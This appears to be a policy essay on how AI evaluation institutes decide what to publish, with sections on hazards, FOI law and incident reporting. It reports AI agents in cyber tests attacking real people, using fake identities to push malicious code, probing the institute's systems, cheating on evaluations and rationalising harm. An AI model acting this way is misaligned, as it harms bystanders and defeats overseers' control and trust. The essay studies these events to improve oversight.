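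- Full task sets. AISI used two private sets of more than 280 questions each, on chemistry and biology, for its Trends Report. It withheld the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". It does share some tests, and the AI Security Institute made dozens of them freely available in November 2024.
- Results on unreleased models. NIST wrote in May 2026 that CAISI had evaluated advanced models "that remain unreleased", but did not name them or describe the results.
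- Detailed chemical and biological findings. In the Trends Report, AISI wrote that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but gave no success rate. It published experts' scores on three tasks that involved interpreting images (42, 48 and 64 percent) without saying what the tasks were.
- Advice to developers, and whether they followed it. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute suggests "mitigations" to companies. The UK government has said that its findings strengthen safeguards "in real systems". Neither statement included a single recommendation or a company's response to one.
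- Tests that a developer refused or the institute abandoned. In January 2026 Narayan declined to say which models the institute had been given access to, which also conceals the ones it was denied.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by UK AISI and SecureBio, is one exception to the last item. It reports that the researchers tried to test Claude Fable 5 and that the model refused the task. Without that disclosure, readers might have assumed that nobody had thought to test it.

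### Hazardous information

Some details of a test would help a reader cause harm. If a model correctly explains a dangerous procedure, the transcript contains that explanation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* treats this as a problem even when companies share transcripts only with outside evaluators. McCaslin and colleagues also warn of "attention hazards", where a report contains no method but draws attackers' interest to a promising idea. An institute could create one by reporting which stage of weapons work a model was best at.

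The risk of helping someone build a weapon can justify withholding questions, answers, transcripts, working attacks and sometimes a breakdown of scores by topic. It does not justify withholding the number of questions, the margin of error, the experts' average score or the number of evaluations an institute has run, because these details would not help anyone build one.

Withholding technical details may also protect less than it used to. Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave four AI coding agents training data and asked them to rebuild published biological software from either a paper's abstract or its full text. On one closed-source tool, agents given only the abstract roughly matched the original on a single narrow measure, and the full paper did not help. On a more complex tool, the full paper raised every agent's average score by about 5 to 9 percent of the original tool's score. No agent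 clearly reproduced the most complex tool. Someone without the training data would find this harder, but an institute that removes details from a report should still consider what a capable model could reconstruct from the rest.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is willing to publish some attacks. In February 2026, it introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended models. It evidently decides case by case, but outsiders don't know what test it applies.

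### Test questions in training data

If an institute publishes its test questions and answers, a later model may memorise them in training, and testers would then mistake memory for ability. A developer could also train a model to refuse or fail the known questions, which would make the model look safer than it is. The "manipulation" in UK AISI's policy presumably refers to something like this.

Memorisation is difficult to measure. Two of the tools in the *ReproBAIT* study had public code, so Muthupandiyan and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts for signs of recall and compared the agents' code with the originals. They found "moderate evidence consistent with memorisation", which varied between agents, but could not tell how much memorisation had raised the scores.

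Questions can also leak without anyone publishing them. When testers use a model on its developer's computers, they send their questions to the developer, which could record them and has the strongest reason to want them. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore mentions "non-logging guarantees" as a way to protect tests.

This reason for withholding applies to questions, answers and marking guides while a test is in use. It doesn't apply to scores, the test's general subject, or a retired test that contains nothing dangerous. An institute can also mark its files with a "canary", a unique string of characters that developers can use to filter the files out of training data, though this works only if they do so. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, mentions canaries as one way to share a test without ruining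 it.

### Commercial confidence

Rivals who learned about a developer's unreleased model, including how good it is and when it will come out, could change their own launch dates or copy the design of its safeguards. According to *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute limits this information to named lists of staff who need it, and uses one code name for each main company and another for each pre-deployment test. Companies would stop confiding in the institute if it leaked, and the UK government wanted it to act as a trusted intermediary between them, partly because competition law limits what they can tell each other.

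xAI had already released Grok when an MP asked in early 2026 whether the institute had assessed it for harms before release, so secrecy could no longer protect the launch. Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, replied that the government does not say which models it tests "due to commercial and security reasons". In March, another MP asked what information the department held on the assessment, and Narayan (2026) gave much the same answer.

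The government was more forthcoming in May, when, according to Westminster Brief, it told Parliament that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they released models. If xAI is one of those companies, this nearly answers the question about Grok, although "engaged with" may mean less than "tested". Ministers had apparently been withholding a fact that they were willing to imply when it reflected well on the institute.

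Commercial confidence covers a model's existence before launch, internal tools and the design of safeguards. It shouldn't cover an accurate result just because the result is bad for sales. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for outside reviewers working inside AI companies. It proposes giving the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive information but leaving editorial control with the reviewers, so that nobody can cut a finding just for being unfavourable.

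### Classified methods

Governments know things about weapons programmes and hostile groups that they can't reveal. An institute that designs a test around this knowledge could expose it by publishing the test, because the questions show what the government knows and may suggest how it found out. The UK government argued when it founded its institute that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, since these require "very sensitive knowledge".

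National security can justify withholding test questions based on intelligence, the threats that prompted those questions, and results that would expose a weakness in national defences. It does not justify withholding a test that any university could run. It also doesn't usually justify concealing the existence of classified testing, which CAISI has announced.

Classification can also keep a finding from people who could act on it, such as the developer who could fix the weakness. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might concern national security. Outsiders find this reason for withholding especially hard to judge because they can't see the material that would show whether the secrecy is justified, so review by someone with security clearance matters more here than for other reasons.

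### Loss of voluntary access

A developer embarrassed by an institute's published findings may deny it access to the next model. UK ministers do not cite this as a reason for not disclosing findings, but the government acknowledged from the start that the institute's evaluations would depend on access to developers' models.

This is the broadest ground for withholding information, so it is the easiest to abuse. A developer might object to the publication of its name, a poor score, a count of its models or even a report on a competitor that did better. An institute that gave way each time would keep its access, but the public would get little of the benefit.

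The available evidence suggests that the risk is smaller than it sounds. UK AISI published unflattering results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release that autumn. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, but the company withheld that model from every organisation outside the United States, so a harsh British report probably wasn't the reason. These are only two cases, and both companies were under unusual public pressure that year. A smaller developer with less to lose might behave differently.

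A law requiring developers to submit models would largely remove this reason for withholding. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that Narayan had defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation. The possibility of such a law gives developers some reason to keep cooperating, even with an institute that annoys them.

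### The European Union's confidentiality rule

The EU has put its grounds for secrecy into law. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. They must protect intellectual property and trade secrets, effective enforcement, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. Articles 53 and 55 apply the same rule to documents from developers of general-purpose models.

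The list of grounds for withholding information does not include keeping a developer cooperative, and the Commission needs that ground less because it has legal powers. Article 78 of the Act also leaves authorities free to issue warnings, and its protection of trade secrets has exceptions, for example when someone reveals wrongdoing in the public interest.

Article 78 imposes no duty to publish test results, so a cautious official could cite it to withhold almost anything a company had marked as secret. Its main advantage over the British arrangement is that readers know the permitted reasons for withholding in advance and can ask which one applies. The British wording, "commercial and security sensitivities", covers many of the same reasons but is too vague to challenge.

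### Ways to publish part of a finding

Delaying publication makes sense for findings that will stop being dangerous or commercially sensitive. AISI shared its results mainly with government and AI companies until December 2025. The Trends Report then revealed that a model had first beaten human experts at solving laboratory problems in mid-2024, about 18 months earlier. People working on biological security who had not received the results had lost that time to prepare. A delay should therefore have an end date. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the manufacturer 90 days to fix it before they publish, and an institute could set a similar limit.

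An institute can also prove that it did not rewrite its plans during the delay. *Evaluation Cards* suggests publishing a hash of any plan that has to stay private. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one letter produces a different string. The institute publishes the hash before testing and the plan afterwards, and anyone can check that they match. Adding random text to the file stops outsiders from guessing a short plan and checking the guess against the hash. Publishing a hash doesn't force the institute to release the plan, but readers will know that one exists.

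An institute can publish a report but redact particular details. Muthupandiyan and colleagues left out the name of the closed-source tool in their comparison because of "commercial sensitivity" and its publication date because the date could identify it. They marked both omissions, but readers still can't look up the original paper and judge whether the comparison was fair. Charnock and colleagues recommend stating whether a redaction affects the conclusions, which is more useful to readers than an unexplained redaction.

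Withholding a developer's name protects the developer but disadvantages its customers. When UK AISI identified five models only by colour in May 2024, Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers did not know whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Even a reader who guessed the company could not have known whether any problem the tests had found still existed.

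Institutes can publish summary scores without revealing the test questions. AISI reported that experts averaged 44 percent on its biology troubleshooting questions and that the best models scored almost 90 percent higher in relative terms, a score of about 83 percent. Readers can't tell from these scores whether the models did as well on the most dangerous topics as on routine ones.

An institute can disclose even less by stating only whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends this as a minimum for companies when publishing exact scores would be a security risk. Readers then can't tell a model just below the threshold from one far below it. The AI Security Institute has written that it is "vital to know how close" a threshold is to being crossed.

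In a confidential review, outsiders see the secret material and publish their opinion of it. In March 2026 a researcher from the testing organisation METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Readers have to trust a few reviewers, and the organisation under review controls what those reviewers can access. An institute could invite such a review of its own unpublished results, but would need to let the reviewers choose which files to open.

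### How much should institutes publish?

The best argument for withholding information is that an institute can release it later but can't retrieve a dangerous detail once people have copied it. The developer is usually the only one who can fix a weakness, and it can do so without the public knowing about it.

Developers have an interest in this private route. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, recognisable as Google DeepMind's, that says the company aims to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk, subject to confidentiality and "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". The assessment gave the framework 50 percent for sharing results and found no commitment to publish evaluation reports. A company would presumably reply that it can be more candid with officials who won't repeat what it tells them.

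Researchers who favour disclosure argue that withholding information also does harm. McCaslin and colleagues write that governments and others need detailed evidence to avoid both excessive and insufficient caution. They cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. An institute has no product to sell, but people who rely on a model are in a similar position if officials know of a serious fault and say nothing. A warning that arrives a month late may be useless if the developer has already released the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

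Civil society groups worry more about the quality of the testing. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, issued in response to UK AISI's change of name, warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear models before they are ready. It called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". UK AISI has several such partnerships, and it can't answer this criticism convincingly without showing outsiders how it tests and what it finds.

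UK AISI has moved towards disclosure since it set out its policy in 2024, as the Trends Report showed. Few people want it to publish instructions for making weapons. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* proposes that companies send institutes the full details in confidence and that institutes publish summaries.

Much of the remaining disagreement is over a factual question, whether developers fix problems after a private warning. People who expect fixes see little need for a public warning, while those who doubt it want publicity as a form of pressure. Narayan has said that the institute "actively works with labs to improve safeguards", but no published record shows how many of its recommendations they accepted. The institute has the evidence that could settle the question, and could safely publish it as a count of recommendations made, accepted, rejected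 and still open.

The two sides also disagree about how much a published detail adds to what an attacker could already find or work out. The answer probably varies from one detail to the next, and the institute's specialists can judge this better than its critics. I would trust them to decide whether to withhold a biological procedure much more than whether the public may know that they tested Grok.

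### From a finding to a published text

Suppose an institute tests an invented model, Heron 2, before its release on 2 March. With the safeguards off, the model correctly answers 78 of 120 private questions about biology laboratory problems (65 percent), compared with an average of 45 percent for 12 specialists. With the safeguards on, an expert finds a way past them in five hours. The developer changes its filters, and the institute confirms on 12 March that the same attack no longer works. The institute also abandons a study with novices because there isn't enough time to finish it.

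| Detail | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name and test dates | Publish after release | The launch is no longer a secret |
| Scores, number of questions and margin of error | Publish | They contain no method |
| Questions and answers | Withhold | They are hazardous, and the test is still in use |
| Topics on which the model did best | Withhold | They could direct an attacker's attention |
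| Method of attack | Give to the developer only | It may work on other models |
| Time the attack took | Publish after the fix | It shows how strong the safeguards were |
| Advice and the developer's response | Publish in general terms | Readers learn whether testing led to a change |
| Abandoned study | Publish | It reveals no hazard and explains a gap |

The institute then asks its counterpart in another country to read the full results, and publishes this on 16 March:

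> The institute tested Heron 2 from 5 to 16 February, before its release. With safeguards off and one attempt per question, the model correctly answered 78 of 120 private questions about biology laboratory problems, or 65 percent (95 percent interval: 56 to 73). Twelve specialists averaged 45 percent. The result suggests that the model can give useful laboratory advice. It does not show that a novice could use that advice to cause harm, and the institute abandoned a study of that question for lack of time. An expert needed five hours to get past the safeguards. The developer then changed the filters as the institute recommended, and on 12 March the same attack failed in all 20 attempts. Other attacks may still work. The institute is withholding the questions, the answers, the results by topic and the method of attack because they could help someone cause harm. A partner institute has read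 the withheld material and agrees that leaving it out does not alter these conclusions.

The developer might ask the institute to remove the five-hour figure, arguing that attackers would learn how much effort to expect. The institute could reasonably refuse, since UK AISI has published similar times and the attack no longer works. The developer would have a better case if it had not yet fixed the filters. The institute could then publish the first paragraph on schedule, say that it was withholding a result on safeguards, and give a release date for that result.

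If an attack fails in all twenty attempts after a developer's fix, the Wilson formula gives an upper bound of about 16 percent on how often it could still succeed. The institute should therefore report the number of attempts, not just announce that the developer has solved the problem.

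## Reporting an institute's own failures

An institute's reasons for withholding information are hardest to trust when the information is about its own failures. In summer 2026, UK AISI had to decide how much to disclose after AI agents it was testing took action against real people on the live internet. It published an account a week after discovering the problem and admitted several mistakes. But in late November outsiders still had to take most of that account on trust, because UK AISI's list of posts did not include the independent review it had planned.

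### The alert before the incident

On 21 July 2026, UK AISI published its study of cheating by AI models. The institute ran each of the five models 475 times, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. Stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones. When testers asked about the cheating, the models both admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

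A set-up error made one UK AISI test impossible to solve. A model kept trying, ran code on an outside internet service and used it to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. UK AISI wrote that nothing had leaked but that the attempt "could have succeeded" against less secure systems. It said it had since taken action to secure its systems further, but the statement Help Net Security quoted doesn't describe the action.

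The alert was a near miss. Like the incident that began four days after the post appeared, it involved a badly set-up task, a route to the internet and an agent that kept looking for another way through. An earlier sign had come in April, when UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (isolated test systems) had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures.

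UK AISI did not mention the July alert when it reported the later incident in its August post. It conceded that it had not revisited its judgement about internet access "quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Readers who know about the alert may ask whether it should have prompted that review, but Help Net Security gives no date for the alert, so they can't tell how much time the institute had to act.

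### What the August report disclosed

UK AISI published its account, *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, as a blog post and a longer technical report. Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026) gives the publication date as 4 August. The institute had been comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, running seven models 122 times in total between 25 and 28 July. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

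Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8 percent. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 percent), and the other five models in none of their 44. None of these rates is a good estimate for a fresh run, because the runs were not independent: some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour the institute had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. That was a quick response, but the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. A diagram of the worst case in the technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), covers 34.5 hours. Readers who remember only "one hour" will badly underestimate how long the agents were active. In a National Cyber Security Centre statement about the summer's incidents in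 general, the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough.

Several features of the test may have contributed to the failure. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable to the agent within the intended limits. UK AISI said this did not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts five possible contributing factors in the 35-page technical report.

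UK AISI defended the open internet access and disabled safeguards as common practice in the field. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, but found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets under those conditions. His criticism is hard to answer, since UK AISI wrote that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The hacking tests, where an agent was most able to harm outsiders, had the loosest controls. The institute did not say in its post who had approved the internet access, when anyone had last reviewed it, or how many runs had the faulty prompt.

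The post does not say how many people were affected. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the agent mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets. A third person became suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. UK AISI cited this in its post as an example of good security practice, but according to the diagram that Willison reproduced, the agent briefly had access to that environment. The institute wrote that some actions had "a limited real-world effect", but left the details to the technical report. Most readers of the post would not realise that the agent had got into a stranger's isolated system.

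UK AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its post. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and told the users concerned. The institute also contacted "other affected parties", but it gave no dates, so readers can't tell how long the two developers waited for an explanation. It also didn't state in the post whether it had informed the police or a regulator.

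In response, the institute announced tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations. It also promised to audit past tests and said it intended to work with METR on an independent review.

UK AISI also defended its work in this account. It called the agents' conduct "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and described the test as controlled. But it had not anticipated the behaviour, and the strangers its agents contacted would not call the test controlled. The AI Incident Database, an outside source, records the event more plainly, listing the institute as the deployer of the agents on its *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page.

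### What the institute did next

On 1 October, UK AISI reported its progress in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It said it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident, had made all three changes with support from the NCSC, and could now resume most testing. It called this the first phase of the work. The August post mentioned no pause beyond the related tests the institute stopped on the day, so anyone relying only on the two posts would have learned of the wider pause as it was ending.

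The table compares the August commitments with the public record at the start of December.

| August commitment | Public record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter control of internet access | Reported as made on 1 October; hacking tests published in December ran without internet access | Done |
| Real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions | Reported as made on 1 October | Done, by the institute's account |
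| Safer evaluation design, with checks that tasks are correctly set up | Reported as made on 1 October; a set-up error affected the tests published in December | Partly done |
| Audit of past evaluations | About 40,000 transcripts scanned by August, according to iTnews; no later post devoted to the outcome | Partly done |
| Analysis of the incident from security and alignment perspectives | Security changes explained on 1 October; alignment analysis published on 23 October | Largely done |
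| Independent review with METR | Not in the institute's list of posts on 25 November | Open |

The error in the December tests was in a router. Help Net Security reported that it let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the simulated network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. UK AISI deserves credit for disclosing the error. But the institute had promised better checks on its set-ups, and this mistake suggests that those checks don't yet catch everything.

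The audit of past tests is the commitment that most needs a published result, because it could uncover incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic described a similar search of its records in more detail. It scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the method, but using a Claude model to look for misconduct by Claude models has an obvious weakness. UK AISI could report whether its search found the ten runs from July.

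On 23 October the institute published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. According to The Indian Express (2026), the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It would agree that an attack would do harm and then carry it out, or justify it by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never wrongly concluded that a target was real, which suggests that its errors were biased towards finishing the task.

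Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Because all the replays started there, the 83 percent does not measure how likely Mythos 5 is to attack someone in an ordinary run.

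In August, UK AISI called the evidence on whether the agent knew its targets were real "a mixed picture". The October experiments make it less likely that the agent would have stopped if it had been better informed. However, they cover only hacking tests, and a model may act differently if it suspects a simulation. They also shift attention from the institute's decisions to the model's reasoning, though both mattered, because an agent with the same faulty reasoning could not have contacted the developers without internet access.

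### A model from aviation

Aviation has had international rules for investigating accidents since 1951, in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Investigations under these rules are meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. A final report sets out factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations in separate sections, so a reader can accept the facts and still dispute the explanation. Investigators normally send a preliminary report on a major accident within 30 days and aim to publish a final one within a year. If they need longer, they issue a statement on each anniversary. A national authority that receives a safety recommendation from another country's investigators has 90 days to explain what it will do or why it will do nothing.

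UK AISI took seven days, which is fast by these standards. Its August report is best read as preliminary, since the analysis was unfinished, but the institute gave no date for a final report. The August report also mixed facts, explanation and self-defence, which Annex 13's format is meant to prevent.

The rules also cover "serious incidents", in which an accident nearly happened. An institute that reported only events that caused harm would miss most of its chances to learn, including the July alert. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for incident information such as preventing a repeat, spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurers. An insurer needs the number of runs and the size of the losses, while another testing organisation needs the exact settings that failed.

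Adapted for an institute, an incident report should contain:

- A timeline that starts with the first unsanctioned action, with the delay before detection shown separately from the time taken to contain it.
- The models, versions and settings, the number of runs, and how many had a fault in the set-up.
- The number of people and organisations that the agents targeted, contacted or gained access to, and the date on which the institute told each group.
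- The institute's own decisions that contributed, including who was responsible for approving the risk (by post, not by name) and when they last reviewed it.
- Earlier warnings and near misses, with what the institute did about each.
- Remedies, each with a deadline, someone responsible and a way for outsiders to tell when it is complete.
- Open questions, the reasons for any omissions, and the date of the next report.

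An institute can report all of this without publishing the agents' methods or identifying the victims. It would probably be most reluctant to publish the timeline and the list of earlier warnings, because they show whether it could have acted sooner.

### Who should check the account

UK AISI investigated its own test, chose which findings to publish and judged whether it had fixed the problems. In aviation, the investigating authority must be independent of both the airline and the regulator. Independence is useful here too. Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators had suggested such incidents were stunts to show off developers' new models, and only someone with access to the original records can determine whether that is true.

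METR is a reasonable choice for the first review because few other organisations can match its experience. It had already reviewed OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic was planning a review with it too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. But METR also tests models, so it may be too forgiving of practices it regards as normal. UK AISI could reduce this problem by adding a reviewer from outside AI testing, such as an accident investigator, and publishing the review's terms before it starts.

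The developers are less suitable. In *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Dey reports that Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep them off the internet by default, check security beforehand and monitor the models throughout. These conditions are sensible and closely resemble the institute's own changes. But if they apply to UK AISI, a company is setting safety rules for the government body that tests its products. Anthropic also has its own reputation to protect. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the agent's behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its monitors probably would not have. Both statements could be true if Anthropic has several monitors, but an outsider would have to test them to find out.

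The NCSC has the technical skill, but it helped UK AISI with the changes and would be checking some of its own work.

A permanent investigator would be better than a new arrangement after every incident. On 12 October Narayan announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require serious incidents and near misses to be reported and ensure that "serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Many details were still undecided, including which organisations would have to report. If the duty covers companies but not the government's own testers, it would not apply to the July incident.

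The review should begin with the 112 runs in which UK AISI found nothing wrong. The institute has already examined the other ten closely, and a missed action is more likely to be among the runs it cleared.

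## Getting information that was not published

People outside government can request unpublished information under freedom of information law, ask a legislator to press for it, or use what auditors and journalists find. These routes have rarely produced test results. Counts, dates and policies are easier to obtain because the usual reasons for secrecy seldom apply to them.

### British law

Anyone can ask a British public authority for recorded information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the authority normally has 20 working days to reply. Requests about UK AISI go to the department it belongs to, which has been DSIT but may soon be the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

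*The Freedom of Information (FOI) Act*, a guide, explains that an authority can refuse a request that is vexatious, repeats an earlier one or would cost too much. In central government the cost limit is £600 or 24 hours of work. The Cabinet Office used this limit to refuse a request about wildfires, according to the law firm Ashurst. The requester argued that officials should have searched with AI tools, but a tribunal found the refusal reasonable because the office didn't have any.

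The Act also exempts some kinds of information. If an exemption is absolute, the authority can withhold the information without considering the public interest. Otherwise it must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The table lists the exemptions most likely to affect an institute, with their closest American equivalents.

| Reason for withholding | UK exemption | Public interest test in the UK | Closest US exemption |
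|---|---|---|---|
| Information from or about the security services | Section 23 | No | 1 or 3 |
| National security | Section 24 | Yes | 1 |
| Policy still in development | Section 35 | Yes | 5 |
| Information given in confidence | Section 41 | Not in the Act, but the law of confidence has a public interest defence | 4 |
| Trade secrets and commercial interests | Section 43 | Yes | 4 |
| Another law forbids release | Section 44 | No | 3 |

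Section 23 is especially hard to overcome. It covers anything that relates to bodies such as GCHQ or that they supplied "directly or indirectly", as The National Archives told a requester when it withheld information under it. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so much of its correspondence with UK AISI about the July incident is probably exempt.

Section 41 covers only information that the authority obtained from someone else, such as a developer's technical documents. It doesn't cover a count that the institute's own staff made, and it usually doesn't cover the terms of an agreement that both sides negotiated. To withhold either on commercial grounds, the department would normally have to rely on section 43 and weigh the public interest.

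An authority can also refuse to say whether it holds the information, if the answer alone would reveal something exempt. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from the regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a man who asked the Department for Work and Pensions about surveillance he said it had carried out on him. The department confirmed that it held some information, and a tribunal later said that this confirmation itself disclosed personal information. Someone who asks whether UK AISI has tested a particular model could easily get the same kind of refusal, as MPs did when they asked ministers about Grok.

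### British requests and their results

How DSIT has handled requests on other subjects gives some idea of how it would treat one about UK AISI. One person asked for three sets of information about the 2024 general election. DSIT said it held nothing on the first and refused the other two under section 24, so the requester complained to the Information Commissioner. The Commissioner did not uphold the complaint in his November 2025 decision, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, but DSIT had released the third set and some information on the second during his investigation.

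Narrow requests seem to do better than broad ones. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used the Act to obtain ChatGPT logs of the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. A few weeks later someone asked for records of any minister's conversations with any AI chatbot, and DSIT refused in its *Response* (2025). In its *Response* (2025) to a separate request, DSIT also withheld its staff's emails about the magazine's request for comment. Officials' discussions of an awkward story are probably harder to get than the records the story was about.

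Appeals can work but are slow. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief, asked whether and how the tax authority, HMRC, used large language models in one of its compliance teams. HMRC confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) reports that when he complained to the Information Commissioner, HMRC said it should never have confirmed this. The Commissioner accepted HMRC's new position, but Elsbury appealed and won. More than a year and a half after his request, the First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) ordered HMRC to state whether it held what he had asked for. If a request about an AI model took that long, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the answer came.

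### American law

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to federal agencies, and a requester can sue an agency that refuses a request or misses its deadline. Agencies may withhold properly classified information (Exemption 1), information that another law protects (Exemption 3), trade secrets and confidential commercial information (Exemption 4), and privileged internal communications, such as legal advice and discussion before a decision (Exemption 5).

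An agency can withhold information under these four exemptions only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law forbids disclosure. None of the four has a public interest test like the one in the British Act. The agency also has to release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In a lawsuit, it usually has to provide a Vaughn index, which describes each document it is withholding and identifies the exemption it is claiming.

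Requests for CAISI's records should go to NIST while the centre remains there. White House offices that only advise the president are not subject to FOIA, so the centre's records could become harder to obtain if its work moves to one of them.

Some American records requests about AI have succeeded. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation, used records from one to describe how the General Services Administration rolled out a set of tools for federal agencies to try AI. The request for the White House's testing framework has been much less successful.

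### The withheld White House framework

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 called for a classified process to decide which models the voluntary testing framework would cover, but did not classify the framework itself. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Another report that day quoted an unnamed official saying that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

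Officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others the next day. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public, and much of the industry, still did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test for choosing models, but told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

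On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate on software vulnerabilities.

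According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) said that "limited resources" would delay its answer, OSTP wanted the request delivered another way, and the other two did not respond in time to the request for faster processing. ONCD's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists 144 overdue requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year, when the office processed 110 and received 13. At that rate it could have cleared the backlog in four to five months, but developers would have released several more models by then.

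Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. It said it wanted only the rules and the names of those taking part, not the classified tests or thresholds. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order faster processing. That month, Semafor reported, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to the government, arguing that it had a "fundamental responsibility" to share how the review worked.

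On 15 September the two sides filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy reduced its request from six categories to four. It dropped its separate requests for lists of participating companies but kept those for the framework, the trusted partners, the legal basis and the terms of GOLD EAGLE. This is probably the September agreement that The Information mentioned when it reported the government's eventual refusal.

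The Office of the National Cyber Director sent the refusal on 30 October, in a letter on behalf of all four defendants. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account.

| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
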